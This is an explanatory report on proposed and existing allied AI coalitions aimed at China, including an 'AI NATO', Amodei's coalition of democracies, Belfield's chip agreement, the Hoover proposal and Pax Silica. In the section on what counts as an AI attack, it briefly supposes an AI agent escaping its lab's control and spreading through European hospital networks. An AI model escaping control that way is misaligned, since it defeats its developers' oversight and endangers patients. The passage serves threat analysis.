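# Allied AI coalitions as a response to China: an "AI NATO", selective alliances and shared safety testing

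## What is an allied AI coalition, and why is China the reason for it?

An allied AI coalition is a standing arrangement in which mostly democratic states coordinate their AI policy, AI hardware supply or AI testing, at least partly because of China. A few partial versions exist, and many more have been proposed. "AI NATO" is a loose label for the most ambitious version, a broad alliance of democracies with common AI rules, shared technology and some duty of mutual defence, though no organisation has that name.

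### Models, chips and the firms behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains it on vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its answers. Training the model and running it when people use it both require compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them.

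*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo addressed to mid-sized states, points out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while the cost of training one does not. Much of the politics follows from this difference. A state of five million people that wants its own frontier model pays the same for training as a state of three hundred million. The memo's rough figure for the most expensive training run of 2025 is $480 million. The hardware costs even more. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Colossus, the largest known AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power draw of 300 megawatts.

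Making an AI chip takes several firms in several countries. An American company usually designs it, most often Nvidia, otherwise Google, Amazon or AMD. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, printing the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The processor also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers took more than 90% of the world's supply of that memory and of the main type of packaging in 2025, leaving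 little for new entrants to buy.

So the most advanced part of the chain runs through the United States and a few of its partners. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argue that this makes compute the part of AI that governments can most easily act on. Unlike data, chips are physical, officials can track them, and they come from very few suppliers.

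Export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying a technology to foreign states or users, are the main tool for acting on it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains. In June 2026 Washington extended the controls to AI models, ordering the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including citizens of allied states, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

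Allied cooperation also involves safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Their official names vary. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, and the United States' is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several of them cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Who has the compute

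In their memo of 24 November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues wrote that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They took the shares from Epoch AI, and the underlying study, by Pilz and colleagues, uses data up to March 2025.

That study's dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity. Its compilers warn that one additional system could shift the distribution noticeably, though they checked the country shares against other data and think them sound. The dataset also records where a supercomputer is located, not who owns it or uses it over the internet, so it doesn't fully support the word "controls". The word may still be roughly right, because ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located.

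A newer estimate, which uses a different method, is similar. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese figure is less certain because it depends on how many chips were smuggled. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute through 2025, but its range runs from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.6 million.

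The allies matter more for the lithography machines and memory they make and the chips they fabricate than for their data centres. A chart by Abecassis and colleagues for October 2025 gives the United States 1,079,000 H100 equivalents, China 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together 79,000. Pooling the G7's data centres would therefore add only about 7% to the US total.

The reason to build a coalition against China, even though it is far behind, is that chips are the one thing holding it back. It has advantages nearly everywhere else, so if the chip constraint loosens, the rest of what it needs is already in place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. But it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, has put more than $150 billion into its chip and AI industry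 since 2014, and has the land and power to run every chip it can plausibly produce.

### Three aims, and where they pull apart

Coalition proposals combine three aims. Members want to keep a technical lead over China. They want the rules for AI, from technical standards to norms on surveillance, to reflect democratic values. They also want to reduce the dangers of the technology itself: the use of AI to design weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

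The values aim stems from a specific grievance, the Chinese government's use of facial recognition against the Uyghur minority. American and allied officials cited it at a summit in July 2021 and argued that human rights would suffer if Beijing shaped global technical standards, Defense News reported. Stavros Lambrinidis, then the EU's ambassador in Washington, said democracies had to write the standards together or someone else would.

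Phillips-Robins and colleagues try to combine the three aims into one argument. They say the states that host and lead AI development decide which safety evaluations developers must pass and which uses are prohibited, so democracies need the lead to put their values into practice. They think a lead by democracies also improves safety, for two reasons. First, authoritarian governments suppress bad news, as the Soviet Union did before Chernobyl, so they are more likely to let a dangerous system run. Second, a close race tempts democracies to cut corners, whereas a comfortable lead gives them time for oversight.

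The Chernobyl analogy offers some evidence about secretive states in general, but rather little about how Chinese laboratories test their models. The point about close races is stronger, but it holds only if the leader uses its lead to take more care. A government could just as well use the time to get further ahead.

The aims can also conflict directly. Suppose a safety institute tests a new American model and finds that the model can, with the right tools and enough attempts, discover an unknown flaw in the software that runs power grids and write the code to exploit it. The institute should tell its allied counterparts quickly and in detail for safety's sake, so that they could repair their own grids and run the same test on other models, including Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But secrecy would better protect the lead, because a rival that learned of the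 result would know the capability is within reach and could use the test method to help bring it out in its own model. Sharing the warning with more partners makes it more useful but also makes a leak more likely.

Stanley-Lockman (2021) argues in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that allied militaries should test AI systems jointly. Part of her reasoning is that a system is more likely to be reliable if it behaves predictably in another country's test environment than if it has only passed tests at home. One obstacle she lists is that exchanging data is sensitive. She suggests that allies could pay to use each other's test facilities under existing agreements, and in doing so learn how much data they are willing to share.

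### From standards to supply chains, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended that the White House have the State Department lead work on an "Emerging Technology Coalition" of like-minded states. *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of the commission's final report, argued that the United States could not counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals alone.

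The members were to align their policies in seven areas: standards and norms; joint research; human rights, including resistance to censorship and surveillance; data-sharing; protecting innovation; training talent; and a joint aid initiative to offer poorer countries an alternative to Chinese digital infrastructure. Export controls and supply chains were two of several items under protecting innovation, but five years later they had become the main focus.

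The commission did not want to cut China off. VentureBeat reported that it also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing about emerging technology, and Schmidt wrote in an article the same year, *The AI revolution and strategic competition with China*, that ending trade and cooperation with China was not a viable path. Schmidt proposed working with allies through NATO, the G7 and other existing bodies, then through newer groups such as the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia), and also building a dedicated coalition. The Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) proposed a similar design, with joint investment, common action against unfair practices, and shared rules.

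By contrast, the British government invited China to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and China signed the closing declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside the United States and the European Union. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the same time. For the moment, rivals could meet to discuss reducing the dangers of AI separately from their competition to lead in it.

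In 2025 the emphasis shifted to exports. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan set out to export the American "stack", meaning chips, cloud services and models as a package, while strengthening export controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, exports have taken most of the administration's international attention since. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented an American AI Export Program with new financing for foreign buyers and a plan to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the American stack. The United States also signed bilateral agreements with India and Japan, and formed Pax Silica, a supply-chain group that had 24 signatories by September 2026. *The Architecture of Trust* (Kucik and Botting, 2026) argues that the AI contest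 will be won by the coalition that deploys trusted systems at scale, including in power grids and telecommunications.

Two developments complicate this turn. The Atlantic Council notes that many of the intended customers now want "digital sovereignty", meaning more control over AI infrastructure, and that some fear Washington could one day use a "kill switch" on systems they depend on. Washington has also relaxed its own controls on China. A January 2026 rule lets officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers case by case, and *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress, estimates that up to a million chips could go to China. Such sales make it harder for Washington to ask allies to give up their own sales to China for the sake of a common lead.

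### Broad and selective alliances

The proposals are for either broad or selective alliances. A broad alliance brings together states that share a form of government and covers many subjects. Examples are the 2021 commission's coalition and the coalition of democracies that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for. A selective alliance admits members for what they contribute and binds them only on a few matters, such as chips or testing. Some selective designs centre on the United States and others leave it out. The proposals differ in who can join, what members must do, how the rules are enforced and who makes decisions.

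The United Arab Emirates shows why membership is contentious. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same data centre in ten countries. The Emirates ranked first, ahead of the United States, and Germany ranked last. But the Emirates is an autocracy, so an alliance of democracies would have to exclude it or make an exception to its own membership rule, while a group that selects for energy and speed of construction would want it as an early member.

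Obligations range from a promise to "synchronize policies", in the commission's words, to a duty not to sell a specific machine to a particular country. More states can sign a vague promise, but it is harder to tell whether they have kept it.

The summary of the NSCAI plan includes no penalty for a member that breaks its commitments. A supply-chain group can penalize such a member without a written rule, because whoever makes the chips can refuse to ship them.

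A coalition may decide by vote or consensus, or its strongest member may decide for it. The commission gave the lead to the State Department. A newer coalition could formally give its members equal votes, but one member has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute on its soil and could overrule the others by restricting access.

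## What would an "AI NATO" commit its members to?

No detailed plan appears to be called "AI NATO". The comparison comes from the trade press, where two outlets have applied it to quite different proposals. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) covers a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. According to a source who spoke to CNBC, Amodei told the heads of government that they should cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, work together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and leave China out. PYMNTS called this "a kind of NATO for AI", meaning a collective security organisation against rival powers. MeriTalk, which reports on government technology, made a similar comparison about the alliance in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But that alliance is mainly an export programme whose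 members are customers, and it includes no promise to defend them.

At the lunch in Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Amodei in calling for a US-led coalition, while Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and assess risks. The lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

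The term "AI NATO" is meaningful only as shorthand for common rules, shared technology and a duty of mutual defence among democracies. Comparing these features with the real NATO helps show how practical they are.

### What would carry over from NATO

Article 5, the core of NATO's founding treaty, treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Every other member must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. The members have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

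NATO's 32 governments decide by consensus. They talk until nobody objects, so any one of them can hold up a decision, as Turkey and Hungary did with Sweden's membership for nearly two years. NATO sets technical standards for supplies and equipment such as ammunition, fuel and radio links, so that one army can use another's supplies, but each member decides which standards to adopt. Members mostly pay for their own forces. A much smaller common budget, around five billion euros a year, pays for headquarters and shared systems, and members contribute according to national income. A member can leave on a year's notice, but the treaty contains no procedure for expelling or fining one.

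Technical standards would transfer most easily. An alliance could agree on how to report an AI incident or guard a data centre, and members could adopt the rules at their own pace. Members would need longer to agree on how a model must perform in a test, because the result depends partly on how hard the tester tries.

A common budget could pay for testing laboratories but not for a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that by 2030 the data centre for the largest training run could draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, after cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private companies now provide that money, and member contributions based on national income would not replace it.

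Of NATO's rules, decision by consensus looks like the worst fit for an AI alliance. The United States can accept 31 other vetoes in NATO partly because it can act alone when the alliance cannot agree. In an AI alliance, members would decide which chips Nvidia may sell and which models American companies may release, and it is hard to imagine the United States giving Luxembourg a veto over either.

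### What counts as an AI attack, and who decides

A duty of mutual defence needs a trigger, and the plans give little detail about what it would be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that members should defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI". He then lists what the coalition should produce or share enough of, including cyberdefences, drones, classified computing capacity and intelligence. This is closer to a procurement plan than to NATO's Article 5, since he names no event that would oblige a member to act.

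NATO already has a policy on cyberattacks. Its members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and in 2021 that a series of smaller ones might together amount to an armed attack. They judge case by case and have never published a threshold. If an adversary used an AI model to find a flaw in a port's control software, then crashed the cranes and killed dockers, the allies could treat it like any other lethal sabotage, because the use of AI would hardly change the legal question.

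Adversaries can stay below that threshold, though. Tadross and Long (2026), in *AI Decision Advantage in NATO*, describe campaigns of sabotage, cyberattack and GPS spoofing designed to fall just short of Article 5. They write for Scale AI, which sells AI to armed forces, so they have an interest in the threat being taken seriously, but the tactic makes obvious sense. A lower threshold for AI would catch more of these campaigns, but it would also have the allies arguing over Article 5 every few weeks.

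Other cases are peculiar to AI, such as foreign spies copying the parameters of an unreleased frontier model. The theft would kill no one and destroy nothing, and governments normally treat espionage as well short of an armed attack. But Amodei compares a state with powerful AI fighting a rival three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. If he is right, the theft could matter more than the loss of an army. An alliance that accepted his premise would have to count the theft as an attack and decide how to respond to a nuclear-armed state.

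Mutual defence deters attackers by threatening retaliation, which would not stop an AI that had escaped by accident. For example, a Chinese laboratory might lose control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent might spread through European hospital networks. *The Coalition*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, distinguishes pacts like NATO, which exist to deter threats, from coalitions, which exist to defeat them. It calls for the United States and China to be on the same side, against the AI. The agent might equally come from a laboratory in California, in which case the source of the attack would be the alliance's own leader.

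Someone also has to establish who carried out an attack. NATO leaves attribution to each member, and it can be slow. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and did billions of dollars of damage, but Britain and the United States did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. After hackers took down Albanian government services in July 2022, Albania blamed Iran and cut diplomatic ties. Its prime minister considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it.

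The evidence available after an AI-enabled attack depends a good deal on what kind of model the attacker used. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer may have records of what the attacker typed. If it was an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines, there may be no records at all. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution paper by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), similarly argues that companies learn about threats by watching the platforms they operate, and that nobody can watch an open model in the same way. A private company, probably an American one, would therefore often hold the best evidence, and a small member would have to rely on Washington's account of it.

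A joint investigation team with a legal right to company records would help, particularly if it could publish its findings. None of the plans provides for one. The closest is a proposal by Zelikow and colleagues for allied evaluators to build dangerous models themselves, partly to learn what signs would show that someone else was doing the same. Without such shared evidence, members could reasonably promise to consult each other and help with repairs, but it would be reckless to promise retaliation.

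### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's proposed coalition is the published plan closest to an AI NATO. Democracies with shared values would found it, and less aligned countries could join later if they met its standards. He ideally wants the whole world to join, so in principle even China could, if its government gave up AI-powered repression.

The supply-chain clause would require the most from members. They would share chips and chip-making machines freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to tighten its own export controls, and allied governments to consider measures like MATCH and OVERWATCH, two bills pending in Congress. Countries that sell chips or chip-making machines would bear most of the cost. The Netherlands would have to restrict sales by ASML, its most valuable company, while Portugal would give up almost nothing. Whether these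 restrictions would slow China down or push it to build faster is disputed.

Members would also coordinate their rules on AI risks. At home, Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model above a set amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. A government could block a model that failed. Internationally, he asks only for "compatible standards", so that companies don't face contradictory demands and regulators can learn from each other.

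The anti-repression clause is stricter. Members "must have safeguards" like those he proposes for the United States, where he wants to ban fully autonomous weapons in law enforcement, stop government agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy law, and give anyone facing government action a right to AI advice as good as the government's. Under two further clauses, members would harmonise drug approvals so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner, and would coordinate economic support if AI causes unemployment that spreads across borders.

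In return, members would get chips, protection and an earlier share of the economic gains. The essay sets out no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks the rules. Amodei wants to make membership as valuable as possible and "the costs of remaining outside it clear", so the implied penalty is losing membership and the chips that come with it. That could work against a small state, but it would be much harder to use against the United States. Taiwan makes most of America's advanced chips, but it also relies on American help against China.

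Amodei proposed a blunter version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described an "entente" in which democracies would gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, scaling up fast and blocking their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI for military superiority and offer its benefits to a widening group of countries in exchange for support. Eventually, their adversaries would be better off accepting the bargain than continuing to compete. The 2026 essay keeps this strategy and adds duties for the members.

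Amodei also offers the reassurance that the coalition would rest on coordination among sovereign states, with each keeping "full authority over its own affairs". This can be true in a legal sense, because a state that signs a treaty is using its authority and can refuse to sign. NATO members have the same freedom, and they give up little by joining because NATO requires so little in domestic law. Amodei's coalition would reach further, into policing, surveillance, drug approval and the release of commercial products.

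Suppose Japanese testers clear a model but American testers judge that it would help someone build a biological weapon. If Japan has full authority, it can let the model go on sale. The other members can accept that decision, which makes the standard advisory, or threaten Japan's chip supply, which leaves Japan with little real authority.

The United States has the opposite problem. By Amodei's own account, American law still allows the bulk purchase of personal data that he wants to stop, so the leading member might fail the coalition's test from the start. If Washington keeps full authority over its exports, it can cut allies off, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic did. A binding duty to share chips freely would take away some of that authority, so it is difficult to see how Amodei can impose the duty and also assure members that they keep full authority. They would still be free to stay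 out or leave, but the coalition intends to put states that do so at a serious disadvantage.

He also does not say who decides which countries are adversaries. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, a hostile commentary on the American supply-chain group of that name, worries that Washington's list of hostile nations could grow to include South Africa or Spain. Spain is a NATO member, so that may be far-fetched, but a coalition built on denial needs a list and an agreed way of changing it. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, praises Amodei's testing proposal but doubts how far a club of democracies can get by itself.

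### Bargains borrowed from the nuclear age

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a two-tier coalition in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The inner tier would jointly build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He modeled this on the 1943 Quebec Agreement, under which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain, and other close allies their industry. The outer tier would also be open to non-democracies. Its members would receive the technology's peaceful benefits if they gave up building their own superintelligence and accepted safety commitments.

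Aschenbrenner based the outer tier on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology. The exchange favours the inner tier, because outer members would give up their programmes at the start but receive the benefits year by year. The inner tier could stop providing those benefits at any time, while an outer member that had dispersed its researchers could not quickly restart its programme. He sets out no procedure for dealing with a member of either tier that breaks the agreement.

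His own precedent shows that the leader can defect. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear sharing with Britain by law. Britain then built a bomb by itself, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Zelikow and colleagues mention the same rupture when they discuss whom to trust with AI secrets.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, gives much more attention to enforcement. He proposes four institutions, each supporting the next. National regulators would require companies to assess the risks of a frontier training run before starting it. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that national rules met common safeguards. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, his counterpart to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a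 US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership.

That partnership would grow in five phases. The allies would agree on a pilot project, carry it out, and gradually increase their investment based on what they learned. They would then merge the remaining frontier projects into it, and make agreements with adversaries only after that. Belfield thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single government or by technology companies. Members would accept the safeguards and train their largest models at shared, heavily guarded sites in return for access to chips and a part in the project.

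Under Belfield's proposal, a defector would face a definite penalty, the loss of new chips. He has good reason to think this could hurt, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. To catch cheats, he would give every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, then add random audits and eventually security features on the chips.

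The penalty would work slowly, however, because a state could keep running the chips it already owns. It also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous concentrations of compute. Belfield says his case weakens if better algorithms reduce that need, or if developers learn to spread training across many smaller sites. He expects the structure to take years or decades. It resembles the Manhattan Project more than NATO because members would own the work jointly, whereas NATO members keep their own armies.

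### The Hoover proposal: a small circle inside larger ones

Zelikow and colleagues start with a narrower task. They want allied governments to find out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced AI, and to prepare countermeasures. They propose a small inner circle to do this, which would build on cooperation between the British and American safety institutes and add other states selectively.

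Proposals differ on which other countries should belong. In 2023 two members of Congress, Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna, introduced the Five AIs Act, which would have built an AI partnership on the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (The Washington Times, 2023). Zelikow and colleagues advise against automatically extending the work to the Five Eyes. That group grew out of wartime signals intelligence, and they want members that are "ready, willing, and able" to do this job.

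The job is unpleasant because it includes training models specifically for their capacity to do harm, much as vaccine researchers handle dangerous pathogens. Members would need staff who can do this, a great deal of compute, and protection against theft by foreign states. In return, they would get early warning and a share in the countermeasures. The paper has no rule for defectors, but because the group depends on sharing secrets, the other members can respond by no longer sharing them with a defector. A departing member would still know the secrets it had already learned, which is a good reason to keep the group small.

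Zelikow and colleagues say that the evaluators should not regulate the industry, because regulation is a national responsibility. The inner circle would pass on relevant findings, and each government would decide what to do with them. This protects national authority better than Amodei's version does, since members would owe each other work and secrecy but would not have to change their domestic laws. However, if two members received the same warning about a model, one of them could still allow it to be sold.

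The paper places a suppliers' group around the inner circle, which would use the choke points in the chip supply chain. In one version, the group would offer the benefits of safe AI in exchange for a promise to accept safeguards, and use export controls to enforce that promise. The paper takes no position on whether to adopt it, because governments had not yet settled their relations with the companies. A still larger community of safety institutes and scientists would discuss common dangers.

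China could join these outer groups, though not the inner one. The paper supports admitting it to the suppliers' group if it creates a safety institute, and cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where allies who share nuclear secrets also sit with other states. But a group that included China could hardly plan how to use the chip choke points against it.

Several of these plans involve some of the same people, so their similarity is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than it looks. Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission, co-wrote the Hoover paper, and Amodei thanks two of its other authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his essay.

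### What NATO itself does with AI

NATO's own AI work covers how its forces and agencies use the technology. NATO does not license models or share out chips. In 2021, its members adopted an AI strategy with principles for responsible use and set up an innovation fund of about a billion dollars (VentureBeat, *NATO launches AI strategy and 1B fund as defense race heats up*). Two years later, the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, hoped to agree rules with China for the responsible military use of AI (The Japan Times, 2023).

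Those shared principles have since come under strain. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence institute, explains that European governments assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the principles. Under the second Trump administration, competition with China led Washington to set aside many of the concerns behind the strategy and prioritise speed. The other members had no way to penalise this. The precedent is discouraging for any alliance-wide AI rulebook because NATO has the strongest habits of cooperation of any alliance and the principles required very little.

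The practical work has gone better. NATO plans a network of drones, ground sensors and satellites along its eastern border, from northern Finland to the Black Sea, according to The Insider's *НАТО прикроет свой восточный фланг от нападения России сетью из дронов*, which relays a Politico report. AI would fly the drones while they search for targets, and a human would decide whether to strike. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the alliance's military transformation, hopes AI can also pass information between equipment from different manufacturers, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*. The allies have so far tried to do this with common standards, which are the part of NATO that an AI alliance could most easily copy. AI may reduce the need for those standards.

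On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models through NATO's communications agency. The models help staff review software, investigate suspicious activity and test repairs. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. The figure counts both the text the models take in and the text they produce, so it is a poor measure of useful work. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators also built and deployed AI agents in an exercise that November, with OpenAI's help.

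The arrangement makes NATO a customer. The head of its communications agency, Dylan Browne, said that data on usage and costs would help it compare competing products, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. The announcement does not oblige members to share chips, adopt a testing standard or treat an AI incident as an attack. But the arrangement leaves part of NATO's cyber defence dependent on a company under American jurisdiction. Allies had already complained about Washington's control over access to the most capable cyber models before their July summit in Ankara, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

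## What does the American supply-chain coalition ask of its partners?

Pax Silica is a US-led group of states that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from mines and power stations to chips and finished models. The State Department launched it in December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. Unlike Amodei's coalition, it already exists, does not require members to be democracies and imposes no duty of mutual defence. Its founding text commits members to very little. In August 2026, however, a leaked draft letter showed that American officials were considering asking them for much more.

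### What the members signed

The Pax Silica Declaration, which accompanies Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is about 450 words long. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on eight parts of the supply chain: software, frontier models, communications networks, chips and other compute, advanced manufacturing, transport, mineral processing and energy. Elsewhere the text uses the verbs "seek", "support" and "intend". The signatories' strongest promise, which covers the full range of AI technology, is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The text doesn't define a trusted partner, and a government that refuses access can still claim that it tried to provide it.

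On export controls, the signatories say only that they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each state keeps its own rules. Japan, for example, could go on selling China the specialty chemicals it makes for chip factories without breaking the Declaration. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express describes the pact as a way to push partners towards export controls. Washington may well hope for this, but no signatory has promised it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators have nonetheless called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce choke points in the chip supply chain.

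The signatories don't name China either, but they promise to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to act against overcapacity and dumping, which are standard American and European complaints about Beijing. The Declaration sets up no secretariat, budget, voting rule or complaints procedure. It also leaves out AI regulation, which probably made it easier for the European Union, with its own AI Act, to sign.

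### Members and what they bring

Eight partner states came to the first summit in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD sent guests. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that all eight signed that day, but according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), the Emirates signed on 14 January 2026, two days after Qatar. India had joined by March.

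Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June, during the second summit. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* also lists Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden as members. The EU and Germany signed the same week. Focus Taiwan (2026) counted nine new signatories that week and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten, perhaps because only one included the EU. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the total after the summit at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

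Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, belongs in that count only loosely because it has not signed the Declaration. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* explains that it instead endorsed the principles in a separate statement with the United States on 27 January 2026. The Dutch position is also unclear, since the Netherlands is missing from Kazakhstan's list but ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) counts it as a member. If both are right, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, waited six months to sign, although the Declaration would not have obliged it to stop any sales.

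Helberg calls the group a "coalition of capabilities", and the description fits its members. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists South Korean memory chips, Gulf energy and capital, Australian and Nordic minerals, Israeli chip design and Filipino assembly. Qatar, the Emirates and Kazakhstan are autocracies, and nothing in the Declaration penalises them for it. Helberg also has diplomatic aims, and said that bringing Israel and Qatar into one American framework "fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation" between them.

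In November 2024, OpenAI proposed a North American compact for AI that would have given the United States and its neighbours easier access to each other's talent, finance and supply chains. Other allies could have joined later. Pax Silica has the same economic purpose but is built around the chip supply chain instead of geography. Canada and Mexico, the natural first partners in OpenAI's compact, are both outside Pax Silica, and Bean reports that critics call their exclusion inconsistent.

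### Thirty-five signatures on a different document

On 25 June 2026, 35 governments signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, usually known as the AI Opportunity Statement. Signing it does not make a state a member of Pax Silica, though news reports sometimes treat the 35 as members. According to Reuters, members can access shared investment opportunities in AI projects, while governments that signed only the statement have agreed symbolically on a "common purpose" and "shared vision" with Washington.

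The statement is more political than the Declaration. Its signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI, which MLex reads as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, want cross-border investment to be easier, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to other countries. A signatory could therefore end up helping to export American AI as well as buying it.

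Most of the selling happens under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects some of them, and the companies behind those packages can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order came five months before Pax Silica and does not require buyers to be members.

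The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" while rejecting global governance of AI. This sovereignty is narrow, because a government that buys an American package can own the data centre and keep its citizens' data at home but will still need an American export licence for newer chips.

Bilateral deals cover some of what the Declaration leaves vague. Japan's statement of 11 December 2025 links Pax Silica to earlier memorandums on critical minerals, shipbuilding and science. Israel signed a strategic partnership on AI on 16 January 2026, which the two governments called a "cornerstone" of Pax Silica (*Joint Statement of the United States and Israel*, Jewish Virtual Library, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has an AI Acceleration Partnership with Washington (*At the US Institute of Peace,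 the US announced new initiatives*, The National, 2026). This suits the United States because each partner negotiates with it alone, so two small members that both want more chips have no common position to bargain from.

### Money, ports and working groups

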